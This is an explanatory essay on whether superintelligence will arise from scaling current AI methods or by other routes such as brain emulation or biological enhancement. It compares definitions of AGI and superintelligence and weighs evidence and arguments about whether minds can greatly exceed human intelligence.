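# Will Superintelligence Come from Scaling Machine Intelligence or by Another Path?

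## What counts as superintelligence, and the routes proposed

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest, including science, planning and dealing with people. None exists yet. Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have proposed several routes to superintelligence. AI companies might keep enlarging the systems they already build, find different methods, or set huge numbers of AI systems to work together. Neuroscientists might copy a human brain into a computer, and biologists might raise human intelligence.

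The question of whether superintelligence will come from scaling machine intelligence combines two questions. The machine question is whether the first superintelligence will be a machine. The methods question is whether today's AI methods would be enough to build it, given more computing power, more data and larger models. In the strict sense, scaling means increasing the computing power, data and model size used with a known method, so only the methods question is about scaling. If scaling is used more loosely to mean any growth of machine intelligence, the machine question is also about scaling.

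The two questions can have different answers. Someone who thinks that AI needs another breakthrough or two, and that engineers will find them long before anyone can scan a whole brain, answers yes to the machine question and no to the methods question. The opposite answers are less natural but still coherent, because today's methods might be sufficient in principle, yet a ban or a chip shortage might let enhanced humans reach superintelligence first.

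### Definitions since 1965

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The passage appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*. Good's definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual person.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is far ahead of even the most capable human brains in nearly all fields. He counted creativity in science, wisdom and social skill among those fields. A machine that could prove theorems but couldn't tell when a colleague was upset would therefore not qualify. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would be made of (a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it would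 have conscious experience. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom later changed his wording. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) required a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book of the same name, as quoted in the online notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, compares the system with "humans", without mentioning the best ones, in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom probably meant little by these changes, but a borderline system could meet one definition and fail another.

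The book also separates three forms of superintelligence, which another set of notes from the same group, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. At ten thousand times human speed, one day in the outside world would feel like 27 years, so such a mind might prefer to be very small or to live in a virtual world.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best on work that splits into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
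- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom's comparison is the gap between other animals and people.

The forms differ in what they are immediately good at. In an example from the reading-group notes, one person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed. Bostrom expected these differences to shrink over time, because each form could eventually build the others.

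The collective form is in some tension with the 1998 exclusion of companies. The two are consistent if a group counts as superintelligent only when it performs well in every area, including conversation, which no human organisation has done.

### Bostrom's five routes and DeepMind's four

Bostrom listed five routes to superintelligence in 2014. One is artificial intelligence, and another is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in great detail and running a computer model of it. Biological enhancement would raise human intelligence directly, and in the 2009 essay Bostrom mentioned drugs for memory and concentration, genetic selection and genetic engineering. Brain-computer interfaces would connect brains to machines. Networks and organisations would make groups of people cleverer through better institutions and tools for working together. He thought that having several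 routes made it more likely that someone would reach superintelligence.

He was less sure which approach would succeed first. In 2009 he wrote that approaches modelled on biology had the more certain prospect of eventual success, because they copy the one physical system known to produce general intelligence, but that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well succeed sooner. Experts also disagreed sharply when Bostrom and his colleague Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. According to the reading-group notes, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence picked brain emulation, compared with 0% of the hundred most cited AI authors.

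A more recent list comes from Google DeepMind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, start from a world that already has AGI and ask how it would get to artificial superintelligence, or ASI. They describe four pathways:

- Scaling compute, models and data continues what produced the recent progress. Nobody knows how further increases in scale would translate into abilities.
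- An algorithmic paradigm shift replaces the current way of building AI with something substantially different, which is close to impossible to forecast.
- Group agent formation means that many AGI systems, through design or through something like a market, come to act as a more capable whole.
- Recursive improvement means that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The result might be explosive, or might fizzle out quickly.

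Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several of these routes at once, with gains on one helping the others. Only scaling has a long enough record to fit forecasts to.

All four DeepMind pathways fall within the first of Bostrom's five routes, artificial intelligence, although group formation also resembles his networks and organisations route, with AI systems in place of people. Starting from the DeepMind list therefore means assuming that superintelligence will come from machines, and leaves open only whether it will come from scaling existing methods. A paradigm shift would clearly not count as scaling. Recursive improvement could count either way, depending on whether the automated researchers merely tune existing methods or discover new ones.

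Groups of AI systems are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a system makes no single copy more intelligent. But they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of the step from AGI to ASI. If only computing power is added, this is scaling in the strict sense, even though it is the group that is superintelligent.

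Brain emulation is hard to classify because "machine" can refer either to the hardware an intelligence runs on or to the source of its abilities. An emulation would run on a computer and have many of a computer's advantages, such as speed and easy copying. But its abilities would come from a person's brain rather than from AI research, which is one reason Bostrom lists it separately. It makes most sense to treat emulation as a rival to the machine intelligence route.

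### What today's methods are

Answering the methods question requires some idea of how engineers build current systems. Most of the computation used to go into pretraining, in which engineers show a large neural network an enormous quantity of mostly human-made text and other data and have it predict what comes next. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the error a little smaller. Facts, grammar and patterns of argument help with prediction, so the network learns them.

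In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the task is to write code, the checker can run the program to test whether it works. Because nobody has to supply an example answer, the method can in principle reward solutions that no person has thought of. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more.

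Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to work on a problem. In the standard approach, the model's parameters no longer change, but it can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many attempts and select the best. The same model may fail a problem with little compute and solve it with much more, so a claim about what a system can do is incomplete without the amount of test-time compute.

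Researchers can predict some effects of scaling up this recipe from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. But Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the recipe as it stands will not reach even human-level AGI, though they cite no survey for this. Their list of missing pieces includes a much larger working memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and dependable decision-making in interactive settings.

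DeepMind calls such additions "evolutions" of the current paradigm and reserves the word "shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures. Much of the disagreement over scaling is about where to draw this boundary. Suppose a laboratory adds continual learning to an otherwise familiar model, makes it a thousand times larger, and gets a superintelligence. By DeepMind's definitions, the current paradigm evolved and succeeded. A sceptic could reply, with some justification, that scaling the existing approach had failed and that continual learning made the difference.

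### Saying that a system has passed the human range

The human range in a field runs from ordinary adults to the best humans in it. Anyone claiming that a system exceeds this range first has to specify whom it is compared with, in how many fields, how reliably it must outperform them, and what time, money and tools each side may use.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that defines levels of AGI, grades the comparison group in the most detail. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system at least the 90th. The fourth level, which Morris and colleagues first named "Virtuoso" and later "Exceptional", starts at the 99th percentile, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025).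 A "Superhuman" system, the highest level, is better than every human.

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill. A system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, and by the same logic its code is compared with that of programmers. That is a much higher standard than the median person, who cannot program. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate it with "Competent", but the two standards differ wherever most people lack the skill.

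Definitions of AGI fall at different points on these levels. Morris and colleagues place one well-known definition, which the chatbots of 2023 already met, at "Emerging". They place several others at "Competent", and OpenAI's, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at "Exceptional". *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, defines "full" AGI as autonomous work at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks, which some other writers would already call superintelligence.

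DeepMind's bar for ASI is much higher than any of these. Genewein and colleagues require a system that, in virtually every domain, can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and can finish at least ten times faster. With twenty thousand experts, the ASI would have to better 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less.

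| Bar | Compared with | Breadth | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Includes learning new skills |
| "Full" AGI, *Keep the Future Human* | Human experts | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Works autonomously, learns efficiently |
| "Superhuman" level, Morris and colleagues | Every individual human | Most cognitive tasks | Includes learning new skills |
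| Superintelligence, Bostrom, 1998 | Best human brains | Practically every field | Must be an intellect, so no companies |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | Experts get ten years and 2010 technology; ASI is about ten times faster |

The scale goes higher than this. The notes in *Superintelligence 6* describe Bostrom's 2014 diagram of machine progress, which marks the point where a single AI system is as capable as the whole of human civilisation and places "strong superintelligence" beyond it.

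The 2010 clause keeps the human standard from rising as better tools make people more capable. Without it, humans could in the extreme case match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because they judge that ten years from then would be too short to build one. They also considered calling a system an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the result, but decided against this, partly because it might set a much higher standard.

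Nobody can run the test that the DeepMind bar calls for, because it would mean isolating twenty thousand experts with old computers for a decade. The nearest substitute may be to compare what a whole research field achieved between 2010 and 2020 with what a system produces from the same starting point without having seen the answers. Even that would cover only one field at a time. Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to measure general intelligence above the human level with a finite set of tests.

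Most of these definitions leave out cost. At $100,000 per person-year (a round figure for illustration), DeepMind's twenty thousand experts would cost $20 billion, so a system that spent $1 billion on the same problem would be cheaper. Spending $1 billion on an everyday task that one competent person finishes in an afternoon would be absurd. Genewein and colleagues make what they call a conservative assumption, that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion job would cost less than $1,000 ten years later. It seems best to report ability and cost separately.

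Reliability is easier to overlook. Users cannot count on a system that only sometimes produces work beyond any human, even though it has shown it can. The economic model in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from this problem. An AI model answers one question correctly and then a nearly identical one wrongly, with the same confidence, and users have trouble telling in advance which will happen. High average accuracy does not solve this. If a project has twenty steps that must all succeed and errors are independent, 90% reliability per step gives a 12% chance of finishing, while 99% gives 82%. Human experts also make mistakes, but they tend to have some idea of where their competence ends. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the prerequisites for generality.

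### A jagged profile, worked through

Breadth causes the most trouble because AI systems have jagged profiles, with abilities far above people's in some tasks and below them in others. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "competent" at short essays and simple coding, but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. These profiles change over time. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system had generated in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

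Imagine a system tested in ten domains, each scored so that the median adult gets 0 and the best human gets 1. If the system scores 3 in eight domains and −0.5 in the other two, its average is (8 × 3 − 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 2.3. No one is the best in the world at all ten, and even a person who was would average only 1. Judged by its average, the system is superintelligent by a wide margin, even though it is worse than most adults in two domains.

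The system fails Bostrom's definitions because eight out of ten is not "virtually all". It also fails DeepMind's definition of ASI, and a score of 3 against the best individual would not by itself show that it could beat a field of twenty thousand. But it comfortably meets DeepMind's definition of AGI, which requires median performance on most tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be like this, already superhuman at many things.

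The levels of Morris and colleagues give a stranger result. A rating depends on the minimum performance over most tasks, and eight out of ten is most. Read literally, the rule rates the system "Superhuman" even though it trails the median adult in two domains, unless one of those domains is something like learning new skills, which Morris and colleagues treat as essential to generality. The rule works tolerably well for "Competent" but seems too lenient for the highest level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to allowing only "narrow" and "general" systems and proposed five degrees of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the step from human percentiles to levels needs further specification, and that no fixed procedure governs later changes to levels or benchmarks.

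Another defect of averages is that they depend on how we divide up the domains. If we split each of the eight strong domains into ten narrower ones and leave the two weak ones whole, the system is superhuman in 80 of 82 domains, or 98%, which a generous judge might accept as "virtually all". Its average rises from 2.3 to 2.9, although the system itself has not changed.

There is a theoretical answer to this. Genewein and colleagues ground their informal definitions in the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks with weights fixed in advance:

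Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ runs over the tasks, V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks weigh more. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the score cannot settle a practical dispute. The score is also still an average, so high enough rewards on some tasks can make up for failure on others, which the verbal definition of ASI does not permit.

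Judging by the weakest domain avoids the trick with the eighty slices, because the lowest score stays at −0.5 however finely one divides the strong areas. But someone who divides the weak areas finely enough will always find a task that a system fails, and by that standard no human is generally intelligent either. It is more sensible to fix a list of domains beforehand, at a level of detail that people care about, and use the lowest score on it. Bostrom's short 1998 list is still useful for this. A system weak in wisdom and social skill would fail it, whatever it achieved in science.

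How much a weak domain matters depends on the work. A system that is superb at mathematics can prove a theorem even if it is poor at negotiation. If it runs a company, it will either negotiate badly or leave the negotiations to a person, whose pace then limits the whole company.

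## Whether there is room above human intelligence

Every route to superintelligence can work only if minds much better than ours are possible. If people were already close to the limit of what any mind can do, more computing power or better genes would add little. The philosopher David Chalmers's argument from extendible methods (ways of making intelligence that people can improve to produce greater intelligence) would fail for the same reason. The evidence that people are not near the limit is fairly strong, though the gap varies a lot from task to task.

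### Where evolution stopped

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and a bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Brains stopped growing roughly where the benefits of more intelligence no longer outweighed these burdens. Researchers still argue over whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply limits brain growth before birth, but both limits come from human biology and have little to do with how intelligent a physical object can be.

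Natural selection also shaped the brain for tasks other than science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences) that humans are adapted to hunt deer and to win a larger share of the meat through clever argument. Einstein had to do physics with a brain adapted to those tasks. Although the brain has trillions of connections, a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

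Evolution is also limited to designs it can reach through a series of small, workable changes. Yudkowsky makes this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), noting that no animal has steel bones or wheels, though engineers routinely use steel and wheels.

The timing of civilisation also suggests that there is room above human intelligence. Farming began about twelve thousand years ago, some five hundred generations, so selection has had little time to improve on the brains that started civilisation. If people built a civilisation soon after they became able to, they are probably closer to the minimum intelligence needed to build one than to the maximum possible. "Soon" is debatable, because people with much the same brains lived without farming for far longer. None of this shows how to exceed human intelligence, and brain size alone is not enough, since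 elephants and sperm whales have much bigger brains than we do.

### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a long horizontal line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He puts the two people so close together because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, with at most minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

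The diagram shows a lot of space above Einstein and a tiny gap between an ordinary person and a genius. These two claims need separate evidence. People who accept that the gap is tiny often conclude that AI will pass through the human range almost before anyone notices.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the gap in intelligence between people is tiny. Its *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The group does not try to estimate how much room there is above human intelligence, so its evidence does not address Yudkowsky's more important claim.

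Similar brains are weak evidence of similar abilities. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse. That doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Even a brain-dead person often has nearly the same brain architecture as a healthy one. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rightly rejects this line of reasoning.

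The time machines took to cross the human range in particular tasks is more informative. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the crossing from beginner to superhuman at about 49 years. Go took more than 30 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020). Draughts programs took around 40 years to go from respectable amateur to world class. In the computer game StarCraft, machines took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020).

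AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image recognition programs needed over 14 years to match an untrained person at sorting photographs into categories, and then only three to match a trained one. Chess programs took longer to cross the human range than to reach the bottom of it, because the first complete program already played like a human beginner. Yudkowsky's diagram, which shows a long climb and then a narrow human band, therefore fits image recognition quite well and board games badly.

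Years are also a poor unit for this. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the 49 years that chess took, that compounds to a factor of about 400 million. They estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) now grows about tenfold a year, including the effect of larger budgets. At that rate, the same increase takes less than nine years. The comparison is crude, since chess programs also gained from better algorithms and bigger budgets, but a crossing that took half a century then could take far less time now.

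### Chess as a measured case

Chess is the best place to look for a ceiling at the human level, because players have a common scale for strength. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

E is the player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. If the player is rated 800 points above the opponent, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 points from 100 games.

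AI Impacts puts a beginner's chess rating at around 800 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, at 2882. By July 2020 the best chess program had reached 3558.

| Pairing | Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka, the first program rated above every human, against Garry Kasparov (2006 ratings) | 51 | 57% |
| Best program of 2020 against Carlsen's peak | 676 | 98% |
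| Example worked above | 800 | 99% |
| Carlsen's peak against a beginner | 2,082 | 99.9994% |

Chess programs improved about as fast after passing the best humans as before, though progress should have slowed if human ability were near the limit. The best programs gained about 2,100 rating points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year, and another 656 in the 14 years after they passed the best humans, or 47 a year. The best human players ended up nearly 700 points below a machine, even though people had studied chess for centuries, with a large literature and real prize money.

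The early ratings are guesses from unclear sources. The later ones come from a list on which programs mostly play each other, so a rating of 2900 there may not mean exactly what it means among people. Elo also measures who wins, not how much cleverer the winner is.

How far machines can surpass people at a task depends on how deep the task is. In noughts and crosses, any attentive adult can already play perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. Draughts has more room for improvement, but still a limited amount. Researchers solved it in 2007, thirteen years after a program beat the second-highest-rated player in history. Chess turned out to be deeper than anyone could tell by playing it. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance, but there must be one, because chess is a finite game and perfect play exists. As programs approach it, more of their games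 should end in draws and their ratings should bunch together.

### Brains and machine hardware

The hardware comparison is lopsided in both directions. The figures below are standard ones, rounded.

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | A few billion cycles a second |
| Signalling speed | About 120 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
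| Working memory | Roughly four to seven items | Around a million words or word-pieces in some language models |
| Passing on knowledge | Speech, about 40 bits a second | Network links, hundreds of billions of bits a second |
| Copying | Not possible | Exact, including everything learned |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one high-end AI chip |
| Exposure to language | Perhaps 100 million words by the early teens | Trillions of words in training |

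Bostrom wrote in 2009 that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one. This comparison is between components, and the speed advantage of a whole system such as a language model is much smaller. A model may write only fifty or a hundred words a second, because each word takes billions of arithmetic steps. A person speaks two or three words a second, so the model is tens of times faster, and most of the millionfold difference is still unused. Bostrom thought that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than speed, though they are harder to predict.

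Copying may be AI's most valuable advantage. Training a surgeon takes over a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Once one AI system has learned a job, its owner can run a thousand copies the same afternoon, stop them when demand falls and restart them later. Identical copies can also pool what they learn. Genewein and colleagues explain that the copies can average the parameter updates from each one's experience, so every copy benefits from situations it never encountered. This pooling has limits, because observing another agent's decisions doesn't always reveal what those decisions caused.

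Brains are far more energy-efficient than AI hardware. A single high-end AI chip draws as much power as 35 brains, and large models run on many chips (though they also serve many users at once). Genewein and colleagues add that analogue computation, which is closer to what neurons do, could in principle use less energy than digital. But machines can make up for lower efficiency by using more power. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, so even if its hardware were a thousand times less efficient than brain tissue, it could do as much computation as five thousand brains.

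Learning from little data is the more interesting human advantage. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's StarCraft program, first had to imitate 971,000 games played by people. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play, which *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* estimates is 1,000 to 10,000 times what a person needs. The language figures in the table also suggest that people learn from less data.

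Some of the machine's advantages could arguably even hurt it. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's view that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think. A machine that can transmit everything may never need such models, and so may never learn to build them. Training on human writing seems to supply at least some of the abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it supplies enough.

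### AIXI, a formal upper bound

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that is the best possible mind by one measure. It has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, the weighted average of rewards introduced earlier.

It begins by treating every computable world as a hypothesis and favouring the simple ones. After each observation, it raises the probability of worlds that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, weighting each remaining world by its probability. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an experiment likely to improve later decisions already has a high expected reward.

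For example, suppose AIXI is predicting coin flips, and the shortest program for "heads and tails alternate" is ten bits longer than the one for "this is a fair coin". Before any flips, AIXI favours the fair coin by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. Then sixteen flips alternate. The alternating hypothesis assigned that sequence a probability of 1, and the fair-coin hypothesis assigned it 2^−16. The odds are now 2^(16−10), or 64 to 1, in favour of alternation.

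In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses coins to rank predictors by generality. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), learns the bias of any coin but cannot detect that heads and tails alternate. A person can detect alternation and many other patterns. Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that makes predictions, eventually finds any pattern that a reasonably short program could produce. This ranking makes sense of the idea that something could be more general than a person, just as a person is more general than Laplace's rule.

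The theory doesn't show how far humans fall below AIXI. Like the score, AIXI is incomputable, partly because some programs run forever and no general test can pick them out. So nobody can build AIXI or calculate its score or ours. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build an engine. But thermodynamics at least lets an engineer calculate that an engine runs at, say, 60% of the maximum efficiency, whereas nobody can say whether a human reaches 60% of AIXI's score or a billionth of 1%.

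Other features of AIXI also limit what it shows. It is best on average over all computable worlds, so a specialised system could still beat it in ours. How it weights hypotheses depends on the programming language used to measure their simplicity, an effect that fades with enough data but can matter before then. And because AIXI is incomputable while its hypotheses are all computable, none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI itself, although recent work has extended the theory to deal with this.

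Computable approximations of AIXI exist, and in theory they keep improving with more computing power, which is a good reason to doubt that intelligence has a natural ceiling at the human level. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal step in intelligence, so superhuman intelligence could be possible and still be out of reach by that method.

### Whether people can already understand everything

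The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a machine could not have a higher kind of mind than people have. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that anyone who can create and criticise explanations can, given time, understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a machine might think faster or remember more than a person, but it could never have ideas that people are in principle unable to understand.

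In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly says that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says that brains and current AI models both come close to being such systems. According to the brokerage site Webull, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that the brain may in theory be able to carry out any computation but is highly inefficient at most of them.

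LeCun's reply also answers Deutsch, whose argument depends heavily on the words "given time". Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. Genewein and colleagues mention collections of training text with three trillion words and word-pieces, which would take that reader roughly a thousand lifetimes. If the evidence for some explanation is scattered across such a collection, no person will find it by reading, however universal their mind.

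Yudkowsky uses the example of an air conditioner to argue that superior strategies can look strange. Someone in 1517 who saw its design wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. But this example arguably supports Deutsch, because people in 1517 had the same brains as people today. They lacked only knowledge of the physics, which a patient teacher could have explained to them.

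Deutsch may therefore be right that human understanding has no fixed boundary. This seems hard to test, because if an idea were beyond human understanding, we could not recognise that it was. Chimpanzees clearly miss a great deal that humans understand, and nobody has shown that a similar gap could not exist between humans and a more intelligent being.

Deutsch's claim, though, has little bearing on whether superintelligence is possible. A machine that could understand only what people can, but ran a thousand times faster and in a thousand copies, would do a million person-years of thinking in one year. That is five times what the twenty thousand experts in DeepMind's definition would do in ten years. If the work divided up reasonably well, the machine would meet that definition. Deutsch's claim would rule out only what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, which does things that people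 can't do at all.

### Whether intelligence has a scale to be higher on

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. No one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is unimpressive in most other ways. On this view, new AI systems will be different from us without being above us.

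Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), responds with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and judging pitches, and no formula combines these skills into one true score. Yet every professional centre fielder is far better than the post's author, because they are better at every one of them. Such a comparison needs no common scale. It fails only when each side is better at something, as is currently the case with humans and AI systems.

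Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs and that no mind can be best at everything. This is true of systems with the same resources, but a system with more resources can be better in every respect. A cheap car trades speed against comfort, while an expensive one can be both faster and more comfortable. An AI developer can also keep several specialised systems and send each problem to the one that handles it best. Together they would be an unusual kind of single mind, but they could still outperform people in every area.

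Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most careful version of the many-dimensions view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that no non-arbitrary method turns this into a single number, much as the average in the earlier ten-domain example depended on how one divided the domains. They expect AI to be "strange", with a jagged profile and errors that few people would make, even in areas where it is brilliant. If that lasts, machines might transform science for decades without ever qualifying as superintelligent in "virtually all" domains. That would be a serious problem for the definition, but less of one for the claim that there is room above human intelligence, since machines would still surpass us at different tasks at different times.

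Kelly also asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. He says every physical quantity has a limit, so intelligence must have one too. But that limit could be far above human intelligence, just as the highest meaningful temperature, which physicists put at about 10^32 degrees, is far above the human body's 37. In chess, at least, people are not at the maximum, because computers play better than the best humans.

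In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes every universe without patterns, where a coin landing heads a thousand times in a row is no reason to expect heads again. Our universe has patterns, he argued, and a mind that is good at finding them can do well in a huge variety of environments. For example, people can walk on the Moon, although they did not evolve to do so.

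The same essay says that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. Crivello quotes its summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, which describes human intelligence as mostly stored in civilisation. This is partly right, since nobody invents calculus in isolation, but it doesn't give people an advantage over machines. An AI system can absorb the written part of civilisation faster than any student, and in some areas can do without it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became far better at Go than any human in three days by playing against itself.

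Chollet's other argument starts from his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so that machines and people can be compared, and efficiency has a maximum. In a later post, reproduced in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet says that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference, and Towell reads Chollet as thinking that human intelligence is already close to that point.

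If Chollet is right and people extract 80% of what an ideal learner would extract from the same experience, a machine could beat them by at most a quarter in efficiency. But skill also depends on the amount of experience, so a limit on efficiency does not limit what a system can do. AlphaStar learned very inefficiently and still became an excellent StarCraft player, because it had far more practice than any person could. A system with half our efficiency and a thousand times our experience would extract five hundred times as much as we do.

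Chollet answers that people can get speed and memory from external tools. Towell, writing on his personal blog, objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but its reader can still think about only a handful at once. Those 500 variables form 124,750 pairs and over 20 million triples. A person checking one per second, eight hours a day, would need about four days for the pairs and two years for the triples. People can write programs to find such patterns, so Towell overstates his case when he calls them invisible to people. But as the program does more of the work, it becomes harder to credit the result to human intelligence.

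### Hard problems and physical limits

Some problems stay hard however clever the solver is. Finding an n-bit secret key by trying every possibility takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine a million times faster than another can handle a key only 20 bits longer in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. If most important problems were like this, a superintelligence would be barely more useful than a bright person with a computer.

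Most theoretical limits on computation do not seem to rule out intelligence above the human level. Genewein and colleagues note that these results usually concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computation. Computer scientists believe that finding the shortest route through a set of cities is intractable in general, yet they have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Better ideas made this possible, and one would expect a better mind to have more of them. Logic also imposes absolute limits. For example, no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, but people have never shown that they can do this either.

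Physics leaves a lot of room above human intelligence. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that minimum would allow about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Rough estimates put the brain at 10^14 to 10^15 signals between neurons each second, so even if each signal counts as a hundred erasures, the brain falls short of the physical limit by a factor of tens of thousands or more. Engineers may never get close to the limit either.

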